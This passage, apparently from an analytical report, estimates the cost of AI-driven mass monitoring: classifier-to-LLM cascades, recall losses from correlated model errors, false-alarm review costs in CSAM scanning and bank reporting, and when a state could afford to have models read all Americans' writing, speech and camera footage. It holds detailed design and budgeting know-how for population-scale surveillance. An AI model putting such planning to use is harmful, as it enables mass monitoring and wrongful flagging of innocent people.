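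This is a reason to doubt the 10% escalation rate assumed for GPT-6 Luna, which receives only items the classifier has already flagged as suspicious. But the models' prices differ so much that the middle stage would be worthwhile even at a much higher rate, provided it did not discard too many of the items the monitor is meant to catch. If the classifier passed its 5% directly to Claude Fable 5.2, a million items would cost $2,610. With GPT-6 Luna in between, they would cost about $1,320 even if it passed on half of what it received.

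Bouchard also derives a rule for setting the thresholds. At the best settings, an extra dollar spent on escalation improves the result by the same amount at every stage. If an extra dollar buys more correct answers at the first threshold than at the second, the operator should escalate more items at the first and fewer at the second.

### The price in missed cases

Recall is the share of the items sought that a check catches. In a monitoring cascade, an item that one stage drops never reaches the next, so every stage can lose some. If the stages err independently, the overall recall is the product of their separate recalls:

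overall recall = r1 × r2 × r3

If each of three stages catches 90%, together they catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. For the three to catch 90% overall, each would have to catch about 96.5%.

A weak first stage therefore limits the whole system, because later stages cannot recover what it misses. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested the automatic chat filter of the streaming site Twitch on a dataset of hateful comments and found that it caught at most 6.4% of them, even at its strictest setting. In *LittleLearner*, the chain of filters kept only 35 to 42% of the suitable pages. The researchers accepted this because they had plenty of text and wanted almost no unsuitable pages to get through. Someone looking for a handful of dangerous messages needs to miss as few of them as possible, even if that means flagging more harmless ones.

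A cascade that searches for particular items should let nearly all of them through at each stage, even if each stage removes only some of the rest. Viola and Jones describe this design for face detection in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. Ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces and 30% of the other image patches would together keep 90% of the faces and about six in a million of the other patches.

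Passing more items to the next stage adds little to the bill if that stage is cheap. In the example, the classifier could pass on 20% of items instead of 5% to catch more of the target cases. GPT-6 Luna's share of the bill would rise from $9 to $35. If Luna classified the extra items as harmless, the total would rise by only 9%, from $279 to $305.

Models tend to find the same items difficult, so their errors are rarely independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. The same algebra gives the chance that two stages both catch an item:

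both catch it = r1 × r2 + ρ × √(r1 × (1 − r1) × r2 × (1 − r2))

The correlation ρ is zero if the stages' errors are independent. For two stages with equal recall, it is one if both miss exactly the same items. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.4 between models judging whether statements were true. At a correlation of 0.3, two stages with 90% recall each have a combined recall of 84%, compared with 81% if their errors were independent. Adding a third stage with the same recall and overlap lowers this to about 79%, compared with 73% for independent errors. The combined recall of three 90% stages can range from 70%, if no two miss the same item, to 90%, if all three miss the same items.

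Correlated errors raise a cascade's recall slightly above the product of its stages' recalls, but they greatly reduce the benefit of having a second model read everything. If two models with 90% recall both read everything and an alarm from either is enough, together they would miss 1% of the target items with independent errors and 3.7% with a correlation of 0.3.

Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes regardless of who built them. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families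 lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

Whether a cascade's savings justify its misses depends on how much harm each miss does. Suppose a monitor is looking for 100 items in a million, and each stage catches 90% of them with independent errors. The cascade finds 73 for $279, and Claude Fable 5.2 reading everything finds 90 for $52,000. The extra 17 cost about $3,000 each. A forum looking for spam would not pay that, but a government looking for planned attacks probably would. For ordinary queries, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that a single large model generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than ten cents. The threshold is much higher in monitoring because the expensive model has to read thousands of harmless items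 for every extra case it finds.

### Measuring what a cascade misses

An operator can count false alarms by checking the alarms, but missed violations raise no alarm to check. Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 test videos from those that TikTok's first stage had passed to the next. Their results measure how well the language model judges those videos, but not how many violations the first stage dropped, which they acknowledge is a risk. Estimating how many violations the system misses requires a person or a stronger model to review a random sample of the items that no stage flagged.

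The sample has to be very large if the items sought are rare. Suppose the classifier in the example catches 90 of the 100 sought items in a million and flags 5% of everything. The other ten are among the 950,000 unflagged items, and a random sample of 10,000 of those has only about a one in ten chance of containing any. Finding none would not be reassuring, because by a standard rule of thumb, zero cases in a sample of n means with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n, which here allows for up to 285 missed items. An operator with a billion items could read a random million of the unflagged ones and expect to find about ten misses, enough for a rough estimate. Using Claude Fable 5.2 for this would cost $52,000. That is many times the $279 the cascade costs per million items, but much less than the $279,000 it costs for the full billion.

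Zeighami and colleagues prove that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. When a collection contains few of the items sought, no method can guarantee high recall from a limited number of labels without flagging a great many harmless items. As a compromise, they concentrate sampling on items with higher suspicion scores, where most of the remaining cases should be. This works if few of the items sought have very low scores, but people who disguise their messages are trying to get very low scores.

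If a model reads the sample, it may overlook the same items as the cascade, and the estimate of misses will be too low. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no human labels. They give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove an error in at least 11%. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

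An operator can also plant messages of a known kind and count how many the cascade catches. This test is cheap and its result is clear, but it covers only the kinds of message the operator thought to write.

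## False alarms and the cost of checking them

A cascade reduces a stream of messages to a list of alarms, which someone must then check. When harmful messages are rare, nearly all the alarms can be false even if the model seldom makes a mistake, because it screens so many harmless messages. Checking the alarms can cost hundreds of times as much as having the models read the messages.

### The cost of ten million false alarms

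Suppose a monitor reads 10 billion messages a day, slightly fewer than the 12 billion that Americans probably send. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages (its false positive rate), it raises 10 million false alarms a day. Someone who sends 36 messages a day would trigger one about once a month.

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, checking takes 333,000 hours a day. That is a day's work for about 42,000 full-time reviewers, and the operator would need to employ about 61,000 to cover weekends and holidays. At $30 an hour, each check costs $1 and a year of checking costs about $3.65 billion.

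GPT-6 Luna can screen a million short messages for $1.80 if the operator sends them in groups of 100 and caches the instruction. At 10 billion messages a day, that comes to $6.6 million a year, so the human checking costs about 550 times as much as the screening.

These figures also change which model the operator should use for the first reading. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $515 million a year for the same job, compared with $6.6 million for GPT-6 Luna, but it would pay for itself if it raised 14% fewer false alarms.

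### A second reading by a model

The operator can have a stronger model check the alarms before any person sees them. Suppose this model reads 10,000 tokens of context for each alarm, such as the rest of the conversation, at $5 per million tokens. Each check costs 5 cents, so 10 million checks a day cost about $180 million a year. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per alarm at $25 per million, that adds about $90 million a year.

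A human check costs $1, so the second reading saves money if it correctly dismisses more than 5% of the alarms, or more than 7.5% if it includes the reasoning. The table shows how the total cost depends on the share of false alarms that the second model wrongly upholds. The total covers the first reading by GPT-6 Luna, the second reading without the reasoning, and the human reviewers.

| False alarms the second model upholds | False positive rate of the pair | False alarms left per day | Reviewers on duty | Total per year |
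|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 5 million | 20,800 | $2.0 billion |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1 million | 4,200 | $554 million |
| 1% | 0.001% | 100,000 | 420 | $226 million |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 42 | $193 million |

The false positive rate the pair must reach depends on how many reviewers the operator has. At two minutes per alarm, one reviewer can check 240 alarms in an eight-hour day, so 1,000 reviewers can check 240,000. The pair can then wrongly flag at most one in 42,000 messages, so the second model must dismiss 97.6% of the first model's false alarms. With 100 reviewers, the pair can wrongly flag at most one in 420,000 messages, and the second model must dismiss 99.76% of the false alarms.

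This is harder than it looks, because the only ordinary messages the second model receives are those the first wrongly flagged. A second model that wrongly flags 1% of all ordinary messages may wrongly flag a much larger share of these. If the two models' false alarms had a correlation of 0.05, the second would confirm about 17% of the first's false alarms, leaving 1.7 million a day for people to check. At a correlation of 0.3, it would confirm 95% of them and be almost useless. The extra context given to the second model should reduce this overlap, but to find out whether it does, the operator has to test the second model on actual alarms from the first.

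If the price of the second reading fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would cost about $20 million a year after two years. In the 1% row of the table, the reviewers would still cost $36.5 million and would become the largest expense.

### How many of the alarms are real

The base rate is the share of all messages that are of the kind the monitor is looking for. Together with the recall and the false positive rate, it determines how many of the alarms are real:

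share of alarms that are real = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose one message in a million is relevant (the base rate), and a monitor catches 90% of relevant messages (its recall) and flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Out of 10 billion messages, 10,000 are relevant and the monitor catches 9,000 of them. It also flags about 10 million harmless messages, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

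Operators rarely know the base rate, but scanning for images of child sexual abuse gives one measurement. The European Commission's *Bericht über die Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which reviews a law allowing companies to scan private messages for such images, reports Microsoft's worldwide totals. In 2024, Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items and identified more than 26,000 as abuse material, or about one in 370,000. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because this count excludes abuse material that the scan missed.

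The next table applies the formula to that rate and four others. It assumes that each model catches 90% of the relevant messages it reads, so the pair catches 81%, and that the second model confirms 1% of the first one's false alarms.

| Base rate | Relevant messages per day | Share of alarms that are real, one reading | Share of alarms that are real, two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 47% | 99% |
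| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 8% | 89% |
| 1 in 370,000 | 27,000 | 0.24% | 18% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.09% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 0.0009% | 0.08% |

In the bottom row, a reviewer who checked every alarm from a single reading would work for almost two years before reaching a real one, and might well miss it. In the top row, nearly every alarm is real after two readings, but there are 8 million of them a day. Better accuracy would not reduce that number, so an operator has to decide which cases to ignore.

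For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate must roughly equal the base rate times the recall. At a base rate of one in a million, the pair could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 1.2 million. That limit is 12 times stricter than the rate in the 1% row of the earlier table, where 420 reviewers could handle the false alarms. Checking a monitor's alarms can therefore be affordable even when more than nine in ten of them are false.

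### Reports of child abuse images

Most scanning for abuse images relies on hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. Google's reviewers rejected only 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in the EU in 2024, or 0.54%, according to the European Commission. That is a share of flagged items, not a false positive rate. If the same share of the items Microsoft's scan flagged had been errors, it would have wrongly flagged about 140 items out of 9.6 billion, or one in 68 million.

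Software can therefore achieve a false positive rate far below 0.1% when it looks for copies of known images. Reading messages for their meaning is more like looking for new abuse images and for adults approaching children. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, uses software to do both. Its moderators saw no reason to act on 13% of the cases the software flagged in 2024, and on 20% in 2023. These figures cover only false alarms, which a company can usually reduce by accepting more misses.

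Meta reported an error rate of 0.12%, but it counted only the decisions it reversed after a complaint. Users complained about roughly 76,900 of the 1.5 million items Meta acted on, and Meta restored about 1,800 of the disputed items, or 2.3%. The reported rate is therefore low partly because few people complained.

The companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house, which forwards them to the police in each country. Police find many more of the reports irrelevant than the companies' error rates would suggest. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, received 205,728 in 2024. It judged 106,353 of them relevant under criminal law, as Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, reports, which means that 48% were not. In Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*,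 the picture is the same for 2026, with more than 500 reports a day and about half of them irrelevant. The flow fell only slightly after the EU law lapsed in April, because several large companies kept scanning on other legal grounds. (Digital Policy Alert lists the law as back in force from July 31.)

Sweden told the Commission that some reports describe things that are legal under Swedish law and that several reports may concern the same user, so the 48% is not the software's error rate. The distinction hardly matters for the police, since an officer also has to look at reports that are correct but useless.

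Only a small share of the reports leads to a case. The BKA passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities from its 205,000 reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, which describes the BKA's officers as already overwhelmed. Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. In 2023, Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with low-priority reports that had been waiting since 2018.

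These backlogs suggest that police need much more than two minutes per alarm. At that speed, three or four full-time employees could check all of Germany's reports. Officers must be spending their time on slower work than a first look, such as identifying the people involved and establishing whether there was a crime. The reports are useful, since a considerable share of child pornography investigations begins with them, according to BDK, a German detectives' union. How many convictions they produce is unknown. Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, a campaigner's critique of the law, quotes the Commission's admission that it cannot establish a clear link between reports and convictions.

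### Reports from banks

American banks have to report transactions that may involve a crime, as well as cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, collects the reports. It received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

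Most of these reports probably never get a careful reading. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the finance and software writer Patrick McKenzie says that nobody reads 99.99% of suspicious activity reports. That must be an exaggeration, since it would leave only 480 readings a year, and just 37 prosecutions nominated for a FinCEN award involved the review of 16,172 filings of various kinds. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that about 4% of 640,000 suspicious activity reports from 2017, or roughly 26,000, led to any follow-up by law enforcement. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Banks file cash reports because of the amount, whether or not anything looks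 wrong, so a low share is less surprising for them.

Investigators use the collection mainly as an archive, which they and other authorised users searched 63.9 million times in 2025. Of the investigations that the tax service's criminal branch opened that year, 88.6% had a filing connected to the main subject, but only 11.7% started from one. So in most cases, investigators already had a suspect when they found the bank's filing.

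So many reports go unread probably because the government lacks the capacity to follow up on them, not because a first reading costs too much. At two minutes each, 80 full-time employees could read all 4.8 million for less than $5 million a year, which the government could have afforded long before language models existed. A model could do it for about $240,000, assuming 10,000 tokens per report at $5 per million. McKenzie recalls that when the system took shape, federal prosecutors could manage only about 100 complex cases a year.

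The expensive human work happens earlier, at the banks, where staff investigate an alert and write it up. FinCEN estimates this takes 1.98 hours per report. A Bank Policy Institute survey, described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, puts it at 21.41 hours. The banks want lighter rules, so they have a reason to give a high figure. At $30 an hour, a year's reports cost about $285 million by FinCEN's estimate and $3.1 billion by the banks'.

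Even at the lower estimate of 1.98 hours per false alarm, checking the 100,000 false alarms that survived a second reading in the earlier example would cost about $2.2 billion a year, compared with $36.5 million at two minutes each. To bring the cost back down to $36.5 million, the pair of models would have to produce about one-sixtieth as many false alarms.

Cheaper models may also increase the number of reports to check. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents at banks to cause a surge in suspicious activity reports, adding noise without necessarily producing more useful leads. A bank faces penalties for failing to report but bears little of the cost of an unnecessary report, so it has reason to use cheap inference to file more.

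### Who does the checking

The German and Swedish backlogs support the view that human checking is the real limit on monitoring. BDK makes a similar argument about proposals for mandatory scanning in Europe, which it expects to produce many more reports with no criminal relevance. This view is right only if a person has to look at an alarm before it leads to any action, and models cannot reduce the alarms to a number that the available people can check. The law can guarantee the first condition. The EU's scanning law, for example, requires companies to provide human oversight and, where necessary, human intervention. The second condition depends on how well models can judge difficult cases and on how common genuine cases are.

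McKenzie expects models to do most of the checking. In his experience, software that used to refer doubtful items to a person increasingly refers them to a "smarter system", which settles some itself and chooses which ones a person sees. He is clearly right on cost, since a check by a model costs 5 cents and a check by a person costs $1. But the second model must not repeat the first one's mistakes, and it can judge a message only if the operator has enough context and that context contains the answer. Rereading a conversation may show that "I'm going to kill him" was about a late delivery. If the threat looks serious, rereading won't show whether the writer has a weapon at home, so someone has to go and find out.

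A state could also act on alarms without checking them. The BKA did something like this in 2025, when it told the web host Flokinet to remove two videos that it described as criminal. Meister found that one showed the composer Hans Zimmer at work on a film score and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. The server had been offline for half a year. The BKA explained that it automatically gathers links from criminal platforms and asks providers to delete the material, and that some links may lead to legal content. Flokinet pointed out the error within two hours, and the BKA withdrew its request three days later, after a journalist asked about it.

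This single small case involved no language model, but it shows what acting on unchecked alarms requires. The action has to be cheap and easy to automate, such as a deletion request or a blocked account, and the state has to accept that many of its targets will be innocent. The cost of checking then falls on those wrongly accused, as it did on Flokinet.

Arrests are different because each one needs police officers, a cell and usually a court. With 10 million false alarms a day, the average American would be wrongly flagged about 11 times a year. If a second reading upheld 1% of them, there would still be one false alarm a year for every nine residents. No police force could arrest that many people, even if it didn't care about mistakes.

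A state that cannot check or act on all its alarms can still rank them. With 1,000 reviewers, it could check the 240,000 most suspicious each day and ignore the rest. Checking would then cost about $88 million a year whatever the false positive rate, but a higher rate would mean that more real cases go unnoticed because false alarms rank above them. The state can still have a model read every message, even with too few reviewers to check all the alarms. It can store the unchecked alarms, as FinCEN does with the banks' reports, until an official takes an interest in someone and asks a model for everything on file about that person.

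## When reading a whole population becomes affordable

At late-2026 prices, a cheap model could read everything Americans write and say for about $240 million a year, provided someone had already transcribed the speech. Having a model look at pictures from every surveillance camera in the country could cost more than a hundred times as much. Any estimate of when a state could afford either has to assume a budget for that state.

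### What counts as affordable

The estimates here use a budget of $1 billion a year, or $2.92 for each of 342 million Americans. That is far less per person than older surveillance cost. According to the American magazine Reason, Verizon used to charge the government $775 for the first month of a wiretap and $500 for each month after that, or $6,275 for a year, while AT&T's fees for a year came to $3,975. Those fees covered access to the line but not the cost of having someone listen to the calls.

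The $1 billion running budget is also small compared with the budgets that might pay for it. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) puts the request for the larger of the two American intelligence budgets at $81.9 billion, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* puts the request for the other at $50.0 billion. $1 billion is about 0.8% of the two together. It is also about 0.5% of the $186.4 billion that state and local governments spent on police in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investments* (2025). However, thousands of separate departments share that money, and none of them could pay for national monitoring alone.

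These budgets also change by much more than $1 billion from year to year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* shows that total intelligence spending rose by $6.7 billion in 2024 and fell by $5.2 billion in 2025. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) lists a military request for 2027 that is $19.1 billion above the 2026 appropriation. Since the government publishes only the totals, outsiders would probably not notice a new $1 billion programme.

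The running budget would be a noticeable expense for a single agency. *Homeland Security*, a summary of the 2026 homeland security bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, lists $10.3 billion for Immigration and Customs Enforcement and $341 million for the department's intelligence and analysis work. The running budget is a tenth of the immigration enforcement funding and nearly three times the intelligence and analysis funding.

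The last yardstick is the human labour that a model would replace. One person's 20,000 tokens a day come to about 15,000 words, which take an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Paying someone $20 an hour to read a year of them would cost about $7,600. Reading the whole country's would cost $2.6 trillion and occupy 65 million full-time readers. A model is roughly 10,000 times cheaper. This comparison shows how much has become possible, but it is a poor measure of what a government would be willing to spend, because nobody was going to buy the labour. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union makes this point about cameras, noting that nobody wants to pay officers to stand watch where almost nothing ever happens.

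### Everything Americans write and say

A quick estimate can start from a round figure of 20,000 tokens per person per day:

20,000 tokens × 365 days × 342 million people ≈ 2.5 quadrillion tokens a year

OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, so reading all 2.5 quadrillion tokens once costs about $250 million. The cost would reach the $1 billion threshold at 40 cents per million tokens, four times the current price.

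Counting stream by stream gives 19,000 tokens instead of 20,000, with a range from 13,000 to 32,000. The next table uses those counts and adds the cost with one of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens.

| What the model reads | Tokens per year (trillions) | Cost at $0.10 | Cost at $8 | Threshold price for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, central count | 222 | $22 million | $1.8 billion | $4.50 |
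| Writing and speech, low count | 1,600 | $160 million | $13 billion | $0.63 |
| Writing and speech, central count | 2,400 | $240 million | $19 billion | $0.42 |
| Writing and speech, high count | 4,000 | $400 million | $32 billion | $0.25 |

With a cheap model, even the high count fits the budget, and it probably has for some time. In February 2025, a model that matched GPT-4's score on a broad academic exam cost 18 cents per million tokens. At that price, reading the central count would have cost about $430 million.

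With the strongest model, reading everything would take about 15% of the 2027 intelligence request. Reading only what people write would cost about $890 million at the half-price rate for jobs that can wait, plus $125 million for a 50-token verdict on each person's day, which together almost exactly equal the budget. A cascade of models would be cheaper. Suppose a small classifier reads all the writing and speech at one cent per million tokens and passes 5% of it to GPT-6 Luna, which passes a tenth of that to Claude Fable 5.2. The reading would then cost about $130 million. Having Claude Fable 5.2 also write a token of reasoning for every token it reads would add $480 million. The total fits the budget, but the first two stages will miss some cases.

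Instructions and verdicts add little to the cost if the model reads each person's day in one request. A 500-token instruction adds 3% to the input, and the verdicts cost about $3 million a year with GPT-6 Luna. If the model judged each of a person's 36 daily messages separately and reread the full instruction each time, the total would rise from $240 million to about $570 million.

Monitoring at this scale also depends on chip supply. Americans produce about 6.5 trillion tokens a day. Erdil's figures imply that one H100 running a model with 8 billion weights can read 22,000 tokens a second, or 1.9 billion a day, so about 3,400 H100s could keep up with the whole country. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $60 million a year.

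At OpenAI's lowest hosted price of 18 cents an hour, transcribing all American speech would cost about $32 billion a year, which is more than having Claude Fable 5.2 read the transcripts. A cheaper hosted option is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which takes in recordings directly. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists its batch price as 25 cents per million audio tokens. At 25 tokens a second, an hour of speech would cost 2.25 cents, and the whole country's speech would cost $4 billion a year if software first removed the silence. All mobile phone calls, at 2.4 trillion minutes a year, would cost about $900 million.

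Buying transcription at list prices would put an agency over budget, but an agency with its own chips should do better. After paying $240 million for reading, it would have $760 million left for transcription. At $2 per chip-hour, each chip would have to transcribe about 465 hours of speech every hour to stay within that amount. Compact open-weight speech models can run at that speed, and some run much faster, so an agency that can host its own models could afford the transcription.

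False alarms could also make reading a whole population unaffordable. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of person-days, people have to check 342,000 alarms a day. At $1 per check, that costs $125 million a year and lowers the threshold price from 42 to 36 cents. At 0.8%, checking uses up the entire $1 billion. The same error rate on single messages instead of whole days would produce about 30 times as many alarms.

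### Dwarkesh's estimate for cameras

The best-known estimate of this kind is Dwarkesh's March 2026 calculation for cameras. He assumed 100 million cameras in America, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera would produce 8,640 frames a day, and all of them together would produce 315 quadrillion tokens a year. Reading them would cost $31.5 billion a year, which he rounds to $30 billion.

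The number of cameras looks about right. Security Sales & Integration's *U.S. Security Camera Penetration Rate Rivals China's, Report Says* (2019) reports one camera for every 4.6 Americans in 2018, or about 70 million. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* forecasts 148 million in North America in 2030. If the US share of those cameras matches its share of the region's population, the country would have about 132 million, and growth at a steady rate from 2018 to 2030 would put the 2026 figure near 107 million. Shops and other businesses own many of these cameras, so a government would also have to get the footage from them.

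One frame every ten seconds is a compromise that would miss some passers-by but catch anyone who lingers.

The figure of 1,000 tokens per frame is probably too high. It is close to Gemini's default for a still image, 1,120 tokens, but Google's *Media resolution* gives a default of 70 for a frame of video and describes that as enough for most recognition and description of actions. Reading text or small details takes 280. Measurements in the GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* are consistent with this. A half-hour news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution, or 106 per second, which is about what one 70-token frame and 25 tokens of sound per second would need. At 70 tokens per frame, Dwarkesh's estimate falls from $31.5 billion to $2.2 billion. One such frame every second would cost $22 billion, less than his original estimate for one every ten seconds.

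Dwarkesh's price of 10 cents was fair for a model that can interpret images, but the actual price depends on how quickly the operator needs an answer. Intercepting a suspect requires immediate answers, but building an archive doesn't. Doubleword's *Qwen3 VL 30B A3B Instruct* lists an open-weight model of this sort at 16 cents per million input tokens for immediate answers and 5 cents for answers within 24 hours. Dwarkesh also left out the cost of the model's output. If the model wrote a 50-token description of every frame, the whole job would cost about $63 billion a year with immediate answers and $19 billion with answers within 24 hours.

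The weakest line is the last one, that a given level of ability gets ten times cheaper every year. With a budget of $1 billion, his scheme becomes affordable at about 0.3 cents per million tokens, a 31.5-fold fall from his starting price. At his rate, prices would reach that level 1.5 years after March 2026. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 13-fold a year on average, which would shorten the wait to 1.3 years, but that average is too fast for a task as routine as describing a street scene. At 4.7-fold a year, their rate for abilities two years old, the wait would be 2.2 years, and at threefold a year it would be 3.1 years.

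Prices since March offer a weak check on the tenfold yearly fall, which would bring the cost of the same ability to 1.8 cents after nine months. Doubleword's overnight price is 5 cents, and Google Cloud charges 12.5 cents in batch for images sent to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These prices don't suggest that tenfold is too cautious, although a cheaper model may describe street scenes equally well, and nobody publishes a constant-quality price for images.

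Dwarkesh adds that by 2030 the whole job might cost less than remodelling the White House. At his rate, it would cost about $3 million a year by March 2030. At the slower rate of a factor of 3, it would cost about $390 million, still well within the running budget. The slower rates delay the date by a year or two but don't change his broader point.

The table gives approximate dates when a $1 billion budget would cover the streams it does not yet cover. Waits start in December 2026, except in the row that uses Dwarkesh's own figures. No row includes the cost of checking alarms.

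| Stream and model | Starting price | Threshold price | At 13 a year | At 4.7 a year | At 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and transcribed speech, strongest model | $8 | $0.42 | Early 2028 | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| All speech as audio, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in batch | $0.25 | $0.063 | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Cameras, Dwarkesh's figures from March 2026 | $0.10 | $0.0032 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
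| Cameras, 70 tokens per frame, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in batch | $0.125 | $0.045 | Spring 2027 | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |

The left-hand date is the most plausible one for the strongest model, because its abilities are new. The actual date may be even earlier. If the price first falls by a factor of 75 a year and slows to a factor of 4.7 after two years, as in Roodman and Bye's data, the wait is only about ten months. The two right-hand columns are better guides for the camera rows. The audio row is the least certain, because the published rates all come from written tests.

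### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from Dwarkesh's $31.5 billion and changes one input at a time. The 5% in the third row is an assumption about how often anything moves in front of a typical camera. That row leaves out the small cost of the software that detects movement. The review row adds $1 for each alarm.

| Input | Range | Yearly cost | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
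| Class of model | $0.05 to $8 per million tokens | $16 billion to $2.5 trillion | 160 |
| Frame rate | One a minute to one a second | $5.3 billion to $315 billion | 60 |
| First stage that drops unchanged frames | Keeps 5% to keeps all | $1.6 billion to $32 billion | 20 |
| Tokens per frame | 70 to 1,120 | $2.2 billion to $35 billion | 16 |
| Number of cameras | 70 million to 148 million | $22 billion to $47 billion | 2.1 |
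| Human review | One alarm per camera per month to one per day | $33 billion to $68 billion | 2.1 |

The class of model comes first only because the strongest models are so expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $2.5 trillion, which nobody would pay. For an operator trying to reduce the $31.5 billion bill, dropping unchanged frames saves the most (a factor of 20), followed by using fewer tokens per frame (a factor of 14) and a slower frame rate (a factor of 6). Switching to the cheapest model only halves the bill, because Dwarkesh had already chosen a cheap one.

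Dropping unchanged frames and using 70 tokens for each remaining frame would cut the bill to about $110 million, which fits today's budget. If prices fell by a factor of 3 a year, the same saving would take more than five years. When camera monitoring becomes affordable therefore depends more on how much detail the operator wants than on exactly how fast prices fall. The cheaper version would show that two people met at a bench at noon, but often not what was written on the envelope.

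Human review, the last item in the table, may decide whether monitoring is affordable. Checking one alarm per camera per month costs $1.2 billion a year, which is small compared with a reading bill of $31.5 billion but exceeds a $1 billion budget even if the reading is free. That budget would pay for ten human checks per camera per year and nothing else. The operator of a national camera system would have to let models settle nearly all the alarms, or skip alarms and keep the descriptions for later searches.

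For writing and speech, the class of model again affects the cost most, by a factor of 160. The transcription method comes next, which can add from a few hundred million dollars to $32 billion. The token count took the most work to estimate, but it changes the cost by a factor of only 2.5.

Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) puts the number of cameras in China at over 600 million, which would raise Dwarkesh's bill to about $190 billion. It also describes a man on a debtors' blacklist whose name and face appeared on a billboard after Beijing's cameras recognised him at a crossing. Facial recognition of that kind uses specialised software, so it did not depend on language models becoming cheap.

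### Flagging messages and linking records

All these calculations assume that a model reads each item once, on its own. That is enough to flag a threatening message, but not to notice that over eight months somebody has changed jobs, stopped calling a brother and started asking about fertiliser, when no single message looks odd.

American courts have recognised that records reveal more when combined. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that seven days of phone location data could be revealing enough to require a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts called such data "a detailed chronicle of a person's physical presence". Language models can also link records without names. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) cites studies in which models matched pseudonymous forum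 accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's age, income and location from their posts.

The most obvious way to link a person's records, having the model reread everything on file each day, quickly becomes very expensive. On day 100 the model reads 100 days of text, and by the end of the first year it has read each token about 183 times on average. This makes the factor r in the cost formula 183, which raises the cost of using GPT-6 Luna from $240 million to about $43 billion. In the second year it would be $130 billion. The real cost would be higher still, because OpenAI charges double the normal input price for long requests.

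A running profile is far cheaper. Suppose the model keeps a 2,000-token summary of each person and rewrites it every day after reading the new text. Reading the old summaries costs $25 million a year and writing the new ones costs $125 million. Including the cost of reading the new text, the total is about $390 million. But each rewrite has to leave out details before anyone knows which ones will matter, so a remark about fertiliser might be dropped within the first month.

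The operator can also store the original text and wait for a reason to read it. Schneier points out that saved data allows surveillance backward in time, without knowing in advance whom to target. Ten years of one person's words come to about 69 million tokens, which Claude Fable 5.2 could read for $555. A government could do that for a million people for $555 million, within a single year's budget of $1 billion. It could also search stored footage. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) notes that people can now ask a model questions about video in ordinary language. Searching a full day of footage from 1,000 cameras with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would cost about $76, at one frame every ten seconds and 70 tokens per frame.

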